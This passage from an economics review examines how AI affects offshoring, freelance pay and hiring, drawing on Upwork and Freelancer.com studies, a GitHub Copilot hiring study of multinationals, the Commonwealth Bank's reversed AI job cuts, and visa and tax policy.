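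They overstate how reliable AI has to be before firms use it to replace people. As the earlier cost comparison showed, trying AI first can save money even if it usually fails, provided that checking its work is cheap and someone else can do the task when it fails. But someone has to do the checking, and experience may raise pay the most in that work.

Suppose one in ten draft contracts contains a serious error, and each missed error costs the firm $1,000. A senior lawyer catches 90% of these errors and a junior catches 80%. If each checks ten contracts a week, the senior saves the firm $100 a week more than the junior. If AI writes the drafts and each lawyer can check 100 a week, the difference rises to $1,000. The senior's judgement is then worth more to the firm because she applies it to more contracts.

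The advantage might not last. If the AI improves until only one draft in a hundred contains an error, the difference falls back to $100. Better AI raises the value of a good reviewer only if the amount of work grows faster than the error rate falls, or if the remaining errors become so subtle that juniors miss most of them. Errors that subtle are plausible in law and software, but much less so in refunds and delivery queries, where a checklist may be enough to catch mistakes.

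### What this means for where the work goes

A firm that compares workers in two countries has to consider differences in experience and knowledge of the client as well as pay. The commoditisation formula can be added to the earlier rule for offshoring. Let g be how many times better the local worker is at the tasks that are not standardised. The firm sends the work abroad when

w > k × g^(1−s) × w*

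As before, w and w* are hourly pay at home and abroad, and k is the coordination factor. This rule and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the literature.

Suppose an experienced employee in Chicago earns $80 an hour, a newcomer in Manila earns $20, k is 2.5 and g is 2. The table shows what it costs in Manila to match an hour of the Chicago employee's output.

| Share of tasks standardised | Cost in Chicago | Cost in Manila | Cheaper place |
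|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $80 | $87 | Chicago |
| 0.5 | $80 | $71 | Manila |
| 0.8 | $80 | $57 | Manila |

The work moves once s passes about 0.32, even though neither wage has changed. If s reached 1, only pay and coordination would matter. So the less output depends on the worker, the more a pay gap between countries affects the choice.

But a newcomer in Chicago benefits from standardisation too. At $50 an hour, she would cost the firm the same as the newcomer in Manila once the cost of coordinating at a distance is included. If AI only makes experience less important, the firm may hire younger people at home. The work is more likely to go abroad if AI also makes coordination easier. If k fell to 1.5, the Chicago newcomer would have to accept $30 an hour to compete.

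Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the AI tool improved agents' written English, especially among those outside the United States, which suggests it may have made communication easier. But nearly all of the agents were already abroad, so the study cannot show whether the tool led the company to move work there. Freelance platforms offer a more direct test because their clients choose between people in many countries.

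The prediction reverses when AI takes over the simple tasks. If a London law firm sends research to Delhi and AI becomes able to do it, the remaining work is advising clients and judging risk, and the quality of that work depends heavily on who does it. Lower pay in Delhi is then a weaker reason to send work there. The same AI could therefore move customer support to cheaper countries while bringing legal work back.

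As workers become more interchangeable, pay may also change within the countries that receive the work. Most of the experienced agents whose advantage shrank in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study were probably outside the United States. A supplier in Manila could replace an experienced agent with a newcomer in the same office.

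## Pay and hiring where freelancers from all countries compete

On Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, a client who needs a web page can compare the hourly rates, ratings and past work of a developer in Ohio and one in Lahore on the same screen. The client can hire either one without opening a foreign office or signing a long contract with a supplier. Most jobs are short, so if AI changes whom clients want to hire, the change should appear within months. Platforms therefore allow a close test of the predictions that pay in different countries converges when distance matters less and that workers compete more on price when they become interchangeable.

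### How much a worker's country matters

Even on a platform, freelancers' pay depends heavily on where they live. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues, 2021) uses data from before ChatGPT on about 100,000 freelancers in 183 countries. All rates were in dollars, and in 87% of jobs the worker and the client were in different countries. Indian freelancers earned on average about a third as much per hour as Americans.

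In an earlier draft of their study, Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues found that the worker's country accounted for 31% of the variance in freelancers' pay. Occupation, experience, test scores, ratings and the other controls together accounted for 24%, and the client's country for almost none. In their 2023 draft, they say more cautiously that the worker's country explains at least a quarter.

Pay varies much less between countries on the platform than off it. If one country's GDP per person is ten times another's, its freelancers earn about 66% more for comparable work, or about 40% more when they work for the same client. Freelancers in richer American states also charge more than those in poorer ones, by a similar proportion, so language and time zones cannot be the main reason for the gap between countries.

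### Why competition has not closed the gap

Freelancers in rich countries might earn more because they do better work in ways that ratings and tests miss, or because they can get better-paid local jobs and refuse to freelance for less. Brinatti and colleagues used exchange rates to tell these explanations apart. When the rupee rises against the dollar, a local job pays an Indian programmer more in dollars, but the programmer's skills don't change.

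Researchers found that when a worker's currency rose by 10%, her dollar pay rose by about 2%. This is close to the rise we would expect if local job options explained the pay differences between countries. This interpretation assumes that exchange rates do not move together with freelancers' productivity. Most of an American's higher rate is therefore probably not worker rent, meaning pay above what she would need to take the work, because she could earn similar money in a local job.

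That leaves the question of why clients pay the higher rate. In Brinatti and colleagues' model, they do so because they do not regard workers from different countries as perfect substitutes. The model gives

response of remote pay to local pay = θ / (ρ + θ)

Here θ measures how readily workers switch between local and remote jobs when pay changes, and ρ measures how readily clients switch between workers from different countries. A response of 0.2, as in the exchange-rate test, means ρ is four times θ. If ρ were infinite, local pay would not matter, and only differences in productivity would remain.

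The model can also illustrate how AI might affect pay, although Brinatti and colleagues did not use it for this. Suppose AI made workers in different countries closer substitutes and doubled ρ. The response of remote pay to local pay would fall from 0.2 to 0.11, and the gap in remote pay between two countries whose local pay differs tenfold would shrink from 58% to 29%. Much of that narrowing could come from lower pay in the richer country, because freelancers' rates follow those of their competitors. When pay in a worker's field rose by 10% because of inflation or exchange rates in competitors' countries, her own pay rose by about 7%.

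Clients treat foreign workers as substitutes more in some occupations than in others. American clients hired someone abroad for 90% of mobile development jobs, but only 33% of corporate law jobs and 30% of grant-writing jobs. All this work was remote, so some jobs were harder to offshore than others even when they could be done from anywhere. Pay gaps between countries were somewhat narrower in occupations that clients offshored more, but the relationship was weak.

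### Who lost work after ChatGPT

AI can also take work from freelancers in all countries at once. Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelancers offering writing, proofreading and copy-editing got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than those in less affected fields. Designers and illustrators had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022.

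The 2% probably understates the loss of work. Most freelancers start no job in a typical month, and the formula Hui and colleagues used to handle those months makes small percentages hard to interpret. They also report that a writer's chance of starting at least one job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its earlier level.

A good record did not protect freelancers, and those with higher past earnings lost more work than others. On several other measures of quality, the difference was estimated too imprecisely to be sure of, so Hui and colleagues call the evidence on top workers suggestive. The best freelancers may have lost more because weaker writers gained more from using AI themselves. Top freelancers also charged more and did not cut their prices much, which would have made them harder to justify hiring when AI was nearly free.

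Studies find that AI's effect on freelancers varies by type of work. *AI and Freelancers* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2025) found that translators lost work and earnings after ChatGPT, while web developers gained both. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research by Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand fell most for short writing and translation jobs. The same research found that in fields where AI is more of a complement, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. This is the opposite of commoditisation, and it fits Autor and Thompson's argument that the effect depends on which tasks AI removes.

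Some of the remaining work may also be harder. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports signs that clients are asking for more complex work. Upwork (2026) says that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than others on the platform, but this could be because better-paid people moved into AI work.

### Whether clients now choose more on price

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested directly for commoditisation. They collected the profiles of 49,610 Upwork freelancers active in 2022 and the 2.26 million contracts those freelancers completed between January 2021 and March 2026. They sorted what a client can see into four groups: how workers describe themselves, their credentials, their reputation on the platform and their hourly rate. The first three are signals of human capital, meaning a worker's skills,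 education and experience.

For each quarter, they built a model that predicts how many contracts a worker gets. The model can process profile text, so the researchers did not have to decide in advance which degrees or skills matter. They ran it with all 16 combinations of the four groups and averaged how much each group raised or lowered a worker's predicted number of contracts. Then they compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in job categories with high and low AI exposure.

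The table compares the most exposed category, translation, with one that has no exposure, such as audio production.

| Change relative to an unexposed category | Since ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per worker | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of human-capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients now give less weight to human capital and more to price. But the percentages are shares of contracts, so they do not mean that clients care 7.8% less about a degree. Because the contributions must add up to the change in predicted contracts, and contracts fell by about 7%, at least one contribution had to be negative, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge.

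The fall in the human-capital signals would probably also appear even if clients chose between translators exactly as before, because a profile shows what a person does for a living. Once demand for translation drops, the word "translator" predicts fewer contracts, and the model attributes this to the profile. An hourly rate reveals much less about someone's occupation, so the small rise for price is probably better evidence of commoditisation than the larger fall for human capital.

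Siddiq and Zhang also checked how much strong profiles and high prices helped workers win contracts. Workers with strong profiles had always won more contracts than those with weak ones, but this advantage shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. Workers who charged more had also won more contracts than those who charged less. Their advantage shrank by 3.2% more in the most exposed category, which could easily be chance, but by 7.9% more in the last four quarters. If clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality, this advantage should have grown.

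These checks are weaker than they look. Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 job categories 2,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. Even in the last four quarters, 12% of the shuffles produced a change in the price gap at least as large as the real one, and 17% matched or exceeded the real change in the gap between strong and weak profiles. Only 0.5% did both, so the combined pattern is more convincing than either change alone.

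Another problem is that the exposure scores probably make the estimated effects too small. Graphic design scores zero and most kinds of software development about 0.05, compared with 0.8 for translation. The study therefore treats most programmers as nearly unaffected and designers as completely unaffected, although Hui and colleagues found that designers lost work because of image generators.

### What a single snapshot of profiles can hide

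Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile and hourly rate only once, in March 2026, so their data can't show whether a freelancer's rate had changed. Suppose a translator charged $40 an hour in 2022 and cut her rate to $20 in 2024 to keep her clients. The data would list her rate as $20 throughout, and the work she kept getting would look like a shift in demand towards cheaper workers rather than the result of her rate cut.

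This is unlikely to explain the whole result. For hourly contracts, Siddiq and Zhang had data on what clients actually paid, and workers with high rates in 2026 had mostly earned high rates before ChatGPT too (the correlation was 0.85). Ratings and past contracts also come from dated records, so the snapshot affects them less. But freelancers who closed their accounts are missing from the data, and they may have lost the most.

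The study also cannot show whether clients now care less about a worker's country, because it counts location as part of how workers describe themselves. If demand is moving towards cheaper freelancers, some of it is probably going to poorer countries, where rates are lower, but nobody has measured this directly with the same data.

Interviews provide some evidence of price cuts. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in 2025, most of them students. One said his community used to have an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, but people had started charging one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then design templates and AI.

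Another freelancer said that when she asked why a client had offered less, he replied, "I can do this with AI, too." The client did not have to use AI, or even be right that it could do the work, to get a lower price. This is the bargaining threat described earlier, but over a single small job. Only three people in Hasan's interviews described pressure on prices directly, so the interviews show how it can happen but not how often.

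One web developer said he had seen clients build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, then get stuck and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. Such clients have less reason than before to hire the cheapest person available.

### Whether AI helped non-native English speakers

If foreign workers are imperfect substitutes partly because of language, ChatGPT should have helped people who write English less well. Cao and Li (2025) tested this by comparing non-native and native English speakers on Upwork in the 11 months before and after ChatGPT's release. Wong (2025) reports their results in *Levelling the playing field*, an article from a research institute at the National University of Singapore.

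Freelancers in general were losing work, but non-native speakers lost less. They also won larger contracts, and those who were already fluent formed more links with clients in rich countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia. Engineers benefited in pay and efficiency, while feedback on administrative and customer service work was mixed.

Cao and Li then repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier. There was no new tool at that time, so any gains should have disappeared, but many remained.

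| Gain of non-native over native speakers | Around the real release | Around the pretend release |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Earnings per job | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Total earnings | 5.5% | 3.2% |

Non-native speakers were evidently catching up before ChatGPT. If they would have continued at the same pace without it, ChatGPT added 2.3 percentage points to their total earnings and almost nothing to their number of jobs. Wong quotes the researchers' warning that their main results may overstate the effect of AI. Many non-native speakers live in rich countries, so a gain for them is not always a gain for cheaper labour.

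### When every application looks good

AI that helps good programmers write clear English also helps bad ones sound competent. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied how this affected hiring on Freelancer.com, another large platform, using about 61,000 small coding jobs from 2021 to 2024 and 2.7 million applications for them. Each application contained a price and a short written proposal.

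Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade the proposals, partly on whether the applicant had read the job post and understood the task. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average bid was $149. Tailoring was a useful signal to clients because it took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job.

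After language models spread, clients gave much less attention to how well a proposal was tailored to the job, and tailoring no longer predicted who would finish the work. Among proposals that workers wrote with the platform's own AI tool, those that took less effort tended to score higher on tailoring. Clients therefore had less reason to trust proposals, and they had more of them to read, because the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

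Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of this loss by modelling the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removing the information in written proposals. In the model, clients then hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they could not compete on price alone, and their ratings and other visible characteristics were a poor guide to their ability. Clients were hardly worse off, because lower prices made up for hiring weaker workers.

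The simulation assumes that proposals become completely useless and that AI does not change how well people work. If AI also improves the work of the weakest programmers, as it did for the weakest support agents, hiring the wrong programmer does the client less harm.

Losing this information may matter more when the freelancer is abroad. A client in Chicago can meet a local candidate or call a former employer she knows. For a stranger in Lahore, the proposal may have been most of the information she had. If she can no longer trust it, she may go back to freelancers she has used before or keep the work at home. AI could then reduce the cost of working with a foreign freelancer while making it harder for a new one to get a first job. Galdin and Silbert did not test for differences by country, so this is only a plausible consequence.

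It also complicates the evidence for commoditisation. Clients might choose on price because AI has made workers more alike, or because clients can no longer tell workers apart. Siddiq and Zhang favour the first explanation because credentials and reputation also lost importance, and AI cannot easily fake a work history. But their measure would show credentials and reputation losing importance whenever demand for an occupation falls.

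The quality of the finished work would be a better test. If workers have become more alike, those who charge less should now do almost as well as those who charge more, but if clients can't tell good workers from bad ones, results should get worse. The share of jobs completed on Freelancer.com barely changed, which weakly supports the first explanation, although completed jobs can still be done badly.

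Compared with a random choice among the average number of applicants, the lowest bidder's chance of winning a coding job on Freelancer.com rose from roughly seven times as high before ChatGPT to ten times as high afterwards. The share of jobs that went to the lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%, but this doesn't show that price mattered less, because the lowest bidder had twice as many rivals.

### What platforms cannot show about salaried jobs

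A freelance job is usually small and self-contained. The average job completed on Freelancer.com in 2024 paid $334. An accountant employed by a company does many connected tasks, knows its systems and staff, and may have to respond to an auditor at short notice. Hui and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to such jobs, because the tasks are bundled and firms have more reason to hire skilled people. The Remote Labor Index also showed that AI agents can complete many self-contained projects without help. AI will probably affect freelancers sooner and more strongly than most employees.

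Pay also adjusts differently on platforms than inside firms. A freelancer's rate can fall by $20 an hour between one contract and the next, while an employer that wants to save money may find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut someone's salary. Clients rarely owe freelancers anything after a job is done, so platforms provide little evidence on the rents that come from unions, pay norms or long service. Unreliable signals, such as cover letters, also matter less inside a firm, because a manager who has worked with someone for a year can judge her work directly.

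Platform data also don't show what happens outside the platform. When a company stops posting writing jobs, it may have given the work to AI, to an employee who uses AI, or to nobody. A writer who disappears from Upwork may be unemployed or may have found a better job. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers use several platforms and that online and ordinary hiring are poor substitutes for each other. This makes it less likely that they missed much work elsewhere, but it also means a fall in freelance rates won't necessarily lower salaries in the same occupation.

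## Whether firms that adopt AI move hiring abroad

AI coding assistants could lead multinationals to hire more programmers in India by making distant work easier to coordinate, or to hire fewer by doing the programmers' work. The best evidence so far comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon 2026), a study of 5,414 multinational firms from January 2021 to June 2025. Raymond and Dillon found that AI reduced hiring, mainly of junior programmers, but they could not tell whether it moved any hiring to India.

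### Using contract dates to find the effect of AI

The firms employ 45 million people worldwide, including 38% of American programmers. All of them already used GitHub Enterprise, a platform where companies store and review code. In January 2023 GitHub began selling these customers Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about the firm's code. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms had bought it. Raymond and Dillon matched GitHub's sales records to hiring data from Revelio Labs, which draws mainly on LinkedIn profiles. Dillon works for the research arm of Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

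Simply comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't would be misleading, because the buyers had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed down unusually sharply in 2022, before the product was on sale to companies. From before to after ChatGPT's release, the buyers' technical hiring fell by about 10% relative to other firms, while their technical workforce grew by almost 7%. A reader could therefore conclude from this comparison that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, depending on which measure they used.

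Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of firms' contract reviews with GitHub. Programmers in a large company cannot install an AI tool until lawyers, security staff and buyers approve it, and these people already meet GitHub at a review scheduled in advance. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an early, convenient chance to buy Copilot, while a firm with a review in November had to wait or arrange a special purchase. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

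Four quarters after a review, technical hiring was about 7% lower than it would otherwise have been. Only about a fifth of firms had Copilot because of the review, so if the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the effect on those firms must have been about five times as large. In logarithms, the calculation is

effect of Copilot = effect of review / rise in adoption = −0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340

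This equals a 29% fall in quarterly technical hiring, from about 55 people per firm to 39.

Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and the firms did not hire fewer accountants after the later reviews. Both findings are evidence against the possibility that technical hiring fell because firms set their hiring budgets around the time of a review. The fall also built up over several months, as expected if firms rolled out the tool gradually.

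### Fewer junior programmers and a higher bar for experienced ones

The table gives Raymond and Dillon's estimates for firms that bought Copilot because of a review. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for each effect.

| Quarterly hiring | Estimated effect of Copilot | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
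| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The 29% and 40% are rough estimates because every range includes zero. The effects of the review itself are more certain. A year after it, monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower and quarterly hiring of junior software engineers was about 10% lower, and neither fall is likely to be due to chance.

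The clearest pattern is that junior hiring fell only in the roles with the most coding. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model estimate how much of each role was coding, using descriptions of jobs that began before Copilot's launch. Coding made up 47% of a software engineer's responsibilities and 7% of a systems engineer's. They estimate that Copilot reduced the share of junior technical recruits who start in code-heavy roles from 72% to 52%.

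Firms made this adjustment without dismissing more people. Departures of technical staff, which include resignations, did not measurably rise after a review, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Advertised technical jobs fell by about 14%, although that estimate is less certain. Adverts stayed open for about as long as before, so firms seem to have wanted fewer recruits rather than had trouble finding them.

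The number of experienced software engineers that firms hired did not clearly change, but the requirements rose. After a review, new experienced hires had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a graduate degree. Firms hired 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while internal moves into these jobs held steady.

These results conflict with the simple prediction that firms will want more junior programmers if AI makes them almost as good as senior ones. That prediction comes from the customer support studies, in which newcomers gained most from AI. Many junior programming jobs consist of small, separate tasks that someone else specifies and checks. An experienced engineer with Copilot can do those tasks herself, so the firm has less need for a junior, however much the tool would have helped him.

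Raymond and Dillon did not measure pay, but they point out that programmers who keep their jobs may still lose bargaining power because there are fewer openings elsewhere.

### What happened to hiring in India

Before Copilot's launch, about 58% of the firms had technical staff in India and 83% had any staff there. Raymond and Dillon compared hiring in India with hiring in each firm's home country among the 4,509 firms that already had staff in India. The table shows the effect of a contract review after four quarters. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors they report.

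| | India | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Number of technical hires, in quarters with any | −6% (−35% to +36%) | −3% (−13% to +8%) |
| Chance of making any technical hire in a quarter | +2.9 points (−0.8 to +6.6) | +1.6 points (−3.3 to +6.5) |

Raymond and Dillon conclude that there is no evidence of a shift to India and that, if anything, their estimates suggest a larger slowdown there. Their second measure casts doubt on that larger slowdown. Firms made technical hires in India in only about 28% of quarters, so a rise of 2.9 percentage points is an increase of about a tenth. This doesn't cancel the fall in the first row, because a firm that starts hiring in India may add only one or two people in a quarter, but it doesn't suggest that firms are pulling back from India either.

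The figures also measure the effect of a review, and the effect of Copilot itself would be about five times as large. The results are consistent with Copilot having either doubled or halved Indian hiring in the firms that bought it. The study therefore provides much better evidence about who gets hired than about where firms hire.

The comparison would also miss some offshoring, because if a bank gives work to Infosys, the new programmers appear as Infosys employees, not the bank's. It does not cover Poland or the Philippines, and LinkedIn data are most complete for North America and Europe. The comparison is best read as a weak test of whether AI made multinationals expand their own Indian offices.

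During the study, Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. The data end in June 2025, before enterprise versions of more autonomous tools, such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, arrived. Today's agents can finish many software tasks that take a person a day or more, so they could replace much more offshore work than Copilot did. They could also affect experienced staff, whose hiring Copilot hardly changed.

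### Whether "AI" job cuts hide offshoring

Some people suspect that companies blame AI for job cuts and then hire lower-paid workers abroad. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* reports that the research firm Forrester predicted this for 2026. Forrester expected firms to find that AI could not do the work, and to give much of it to "lower-wage human workers, offshore or at lower salary".

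Forrester supported this forecast with the figure that 55% of companies that cut staff in favour of automation regretted it, but that figure does not show whom those companies hired next, or where. Forrester also said that some firms use AI as an excuse for cuts they make because business is weak, or because they hope AI will be able to do the work later. The real reason for a job cut attributed to AI could therefore be something other than offshoring.

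The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's job cuts show how hard such a claim is to check. In July 2025 the bank announced 90 job cuts, including 45 in direct banking, because of a new AI voice bot, according to Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025). A spokesman quoted in Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) said AI was helping customers get help faster.

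The bank told the Finance Sector Union that the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching staff. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the union's members disputed this. Particle.news' *CBA Reverses AI-Linked Job Cuts, Apologizes to 45 Staff*, an automated news summary, gives the bank's figure as 2,000 fewer calls a week and says workers described overtime and managers answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal.

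In August the bank withdrew the 45 cuts and let the staff stay, move to another job in the bank or leave. It said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

The union had also accused the bank of "sneakily offshoring work to India". It had emerged earlier that year that the bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India, according to the Australian Computer Society. But software engineers do not answer customers' calls, and the bank disputed that it was hiring for similar roles there, according to Particle.news. The case is good evidence that the bank overestimated what its bot could do, but not that people in India took over the 45 jobs. We don't know how the number of calls actually changed, or whether any of the 45 jobs had a counterpart abroad.

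Other companies have openly given both reasons, as Clifford Chance did for its London job cuts.

Forrester's own example was Amazon's checkout-free shops, where customers could take goods and leave without going to a till. ITPro says remote workers in India largely ran the system, though Amazon has disputed this. If ITPro is right, foreign workers were doing work that customers thought was automatic. That would mean the AI needed more human help than it seemed to, which is different from dismissing office staff and secretly rehiring abroad. There is no documented case of any of these three companies doing that.

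### Other reasons firms hired less

Much of the hiring slowdown was unrelated to AI or offshoring. Technical hiring at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, coincidentally the same figure as their estimate of Copilot's effect. They calculated how much of the fall Copilot could explain under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of the fall due to Copilot |
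|---|---|
| All firms respond as the average firm did to a review | 10% |
| Only buyers who bought because of a review hired less | 19% |
| All buyers responded as strongly as those did | 51% |

Even by the highest figure, other causes account for about half the slowdown. Monthly hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7% of their workforce in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

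Higher interest rates are the leading alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in hiring. The US Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates make borrowing for new projects more expensive, and firms that postpone projects need fewer recruits. In EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, the economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out.

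They also explain why a hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. A firm can maintain its number of 40-year-olds without recruiting any, because younger colleagues grow into that age group. But the number of staff aged 22 to 25 depends almost entirely on new graduates, so it falls when hiring stops, even if the firm dismisses nobody. This is a fair objection to payroll studies that found falling employment among young workers in exposed jobs, which a later section covers. It does not explain Raymond and Dillon's results, because firms with early and late contract reviews faced the same interest rates.

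The New York Fed reached a similar view about timing. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), an article on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, compared job adverts in occupations with high and low AI exposure. Adverts in exposed occupations fell behind, but the gap opened before ChatGPT's release and stopped growing after 2023. Within exposed occupations, adverts for junior and senior jobs moved roughly in parallel. The article concludes that AI may have contributed to the slowdown but was "not the main driver".

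This result and Raymond and Dillon's finding on junior programmers can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The New York Fed averaged over many occupations and over firms with and without AI. Raymond and Dillon also found no general fall in junior hiring relative to experienced hiring when they pooled all technical roles. The difference appeared only when they separated coding-heavy jobs from the rest.

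Employers' accounts also suggest modest effects. Liberty Street Economics reports that more than 60% of service firms in the New York Fed's 2026 regional survey used AI, up from 40% a year earlier. Layoffs because of AI remained uncommon, and more firms retrained staff than changed their headcount. Some hired less because of AI, while others hired people to help them use it.

Remote work is another possible cause. Athreya (2026), in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*, cites New York Fed research on what it means for entry-level graduates. One likely problem is training, since a new graduate working from home cannot easily ask a colleague at the next desk. Remote work may also have encouraged offshoring, because a manager in Chicago who has learned to run a team working from home has already solved some of the problems of running a team in India. That would make offshore teams easier to coordinate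 even without AI.

American tax rules changed at the same time. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for software development over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen years for work done abroad, instead of deducting the full cost in the year they paid it. A start-up that earned $10 million and spent all of it on American programmers would have made no profit, but it could deduct only $1 million in the first year, so it would owe tax on $9 million. If the programmers were abroad, it could deduct only about $330,000.

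Raymond and Dillon list the loss of the immediate tax deduction for development work as a possible cause of reduced technical hiring in 2022. The loss cannot explain a move abroad, because it penalised foreign development more than domestic development. A law passed in July 2025 restored the deduction for work in the United States but not for work abroad.

### How visa limits push work abroad

Limits on skilled immigration give firms a reason to offshore that is unrelated to AI. If an American company cannot get a visa for an Indian engineer, it may hire her in Bangalore instead. The yearly limit on new H-1B visas, the main visa for such workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004.

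In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), Glennon linked visa records to data on American multinationals and their foreign offices. After the visa limit fell, firms that depended on skilled foreign workers increased employment at their foreign offices by 27% more than firms that depended on them less, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). American Bazaar reports that the jobs went particularly to India, Canada and China. Among the firms best placed to move work, each rejected visa led to 0.9 hires abroad.

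That last figure does not apply to every employer, since a small company with no foreign office can't respond in this way. But multinationals employ about a quarter of private-sector workers in the United States and do 80% of its research and development, according to the Cato Institute. Glennon's results also mean that a growing Indian office does not by itself show that AI has made offshoring easier.

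In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. This adds about $16 an hour to the cost of an engineer who stays three years and works full time. In the earlier example, with wages of $80 an hour at home and $20 abroad, the fee raises the American cost to $96. Sending a task abroad then saves money if it takes less than 4.8 times as long there, rather than 4 times.

The legal status of the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is unsettled. In June 2026 a federal judge struck it down in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Nate Raymond, Reuters, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump renewed the fee in September even though the courts had blocked it (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against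 H-1B Visa Holders*).

In August, the Department of Homeland Security also proposed a regulation, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), that would charge employers $103,265 for each petition that counts towards the yearly limit or falls under the advanced-degree exemption. None of this affected Raymond and Dillon's results, because their data end before the first fee, but studies of hiring in 2026 will have to account for it.

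Some American politicians want to tax offshoring directly. The best-known proposal, the HIRE Act, which Senator Bernie Moreno introduced in September 2025, would put a 25% tax on companies' payments to foreigners for services that benefit American consumers. In the same example, the tax would in effect raise the foreign wage from $20 to $25, so sending a task abroad would save money only if it took less than 3.2 times as long there. No such tax applied in the period these studies cover.

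A tax like this would send some of the work back to American employees and some to AI. In the earlier example of AI with a human check, AI had to succeed 20% of the time to be worth trying before paying an offshore team $300. The tax would raise the team's cost to $375 and lower the required success rate to 16%.

### What data would separate AI from offshoring

Announcements of job cuts usually say only how many jobs a firm will cut and why. To check the stated reason, researchers would also need to know how many people do the same work abroad, including at suppliers, and how much work gets done, because each possible cause should affect these figures differently.

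| Cause | Staff at home | Staff abroad, including suppliers | Work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI substitution | Falls | Steady or falls | Steady or rises |
| Offshoring | Falls | Rises | Steady or rises |
| Weak demand | Falls | Steady or falls | Falls |

At the Commonwealth Bank, for example, call records would show how much work the bot had taken over, and staff and supplier records from India would show whether anyone there was answering the remaining calls. The bank has this information, but outsiders do not. Firms rarely publish staff numbers by both task and country, and almost never publish how many people a supplier assigns to their work.

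Even these records would not show whether AI had caused the offshoring. A firm might cut staff in Ohio and hire in Manila because AI now helps the Manila team understand the work, or because a visa fee made its American office more expensive, and the records would look the same in both cases. To separate the two causes, researchers need firms that got AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, as with the GitHub contract reviews.

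Repeating that study with more firms would not be enough, because a review led only about a fifth of firms to buy Copilot. If Copilot had raised Indian hiring by 50% in the firms that bought it, a rough calculation suggests that researchers would need about 37 times as many firms as the study had to have a good chance of detecting the rise. They would need fewer than twice as many if every firm had bought Copilot at its review and none before.

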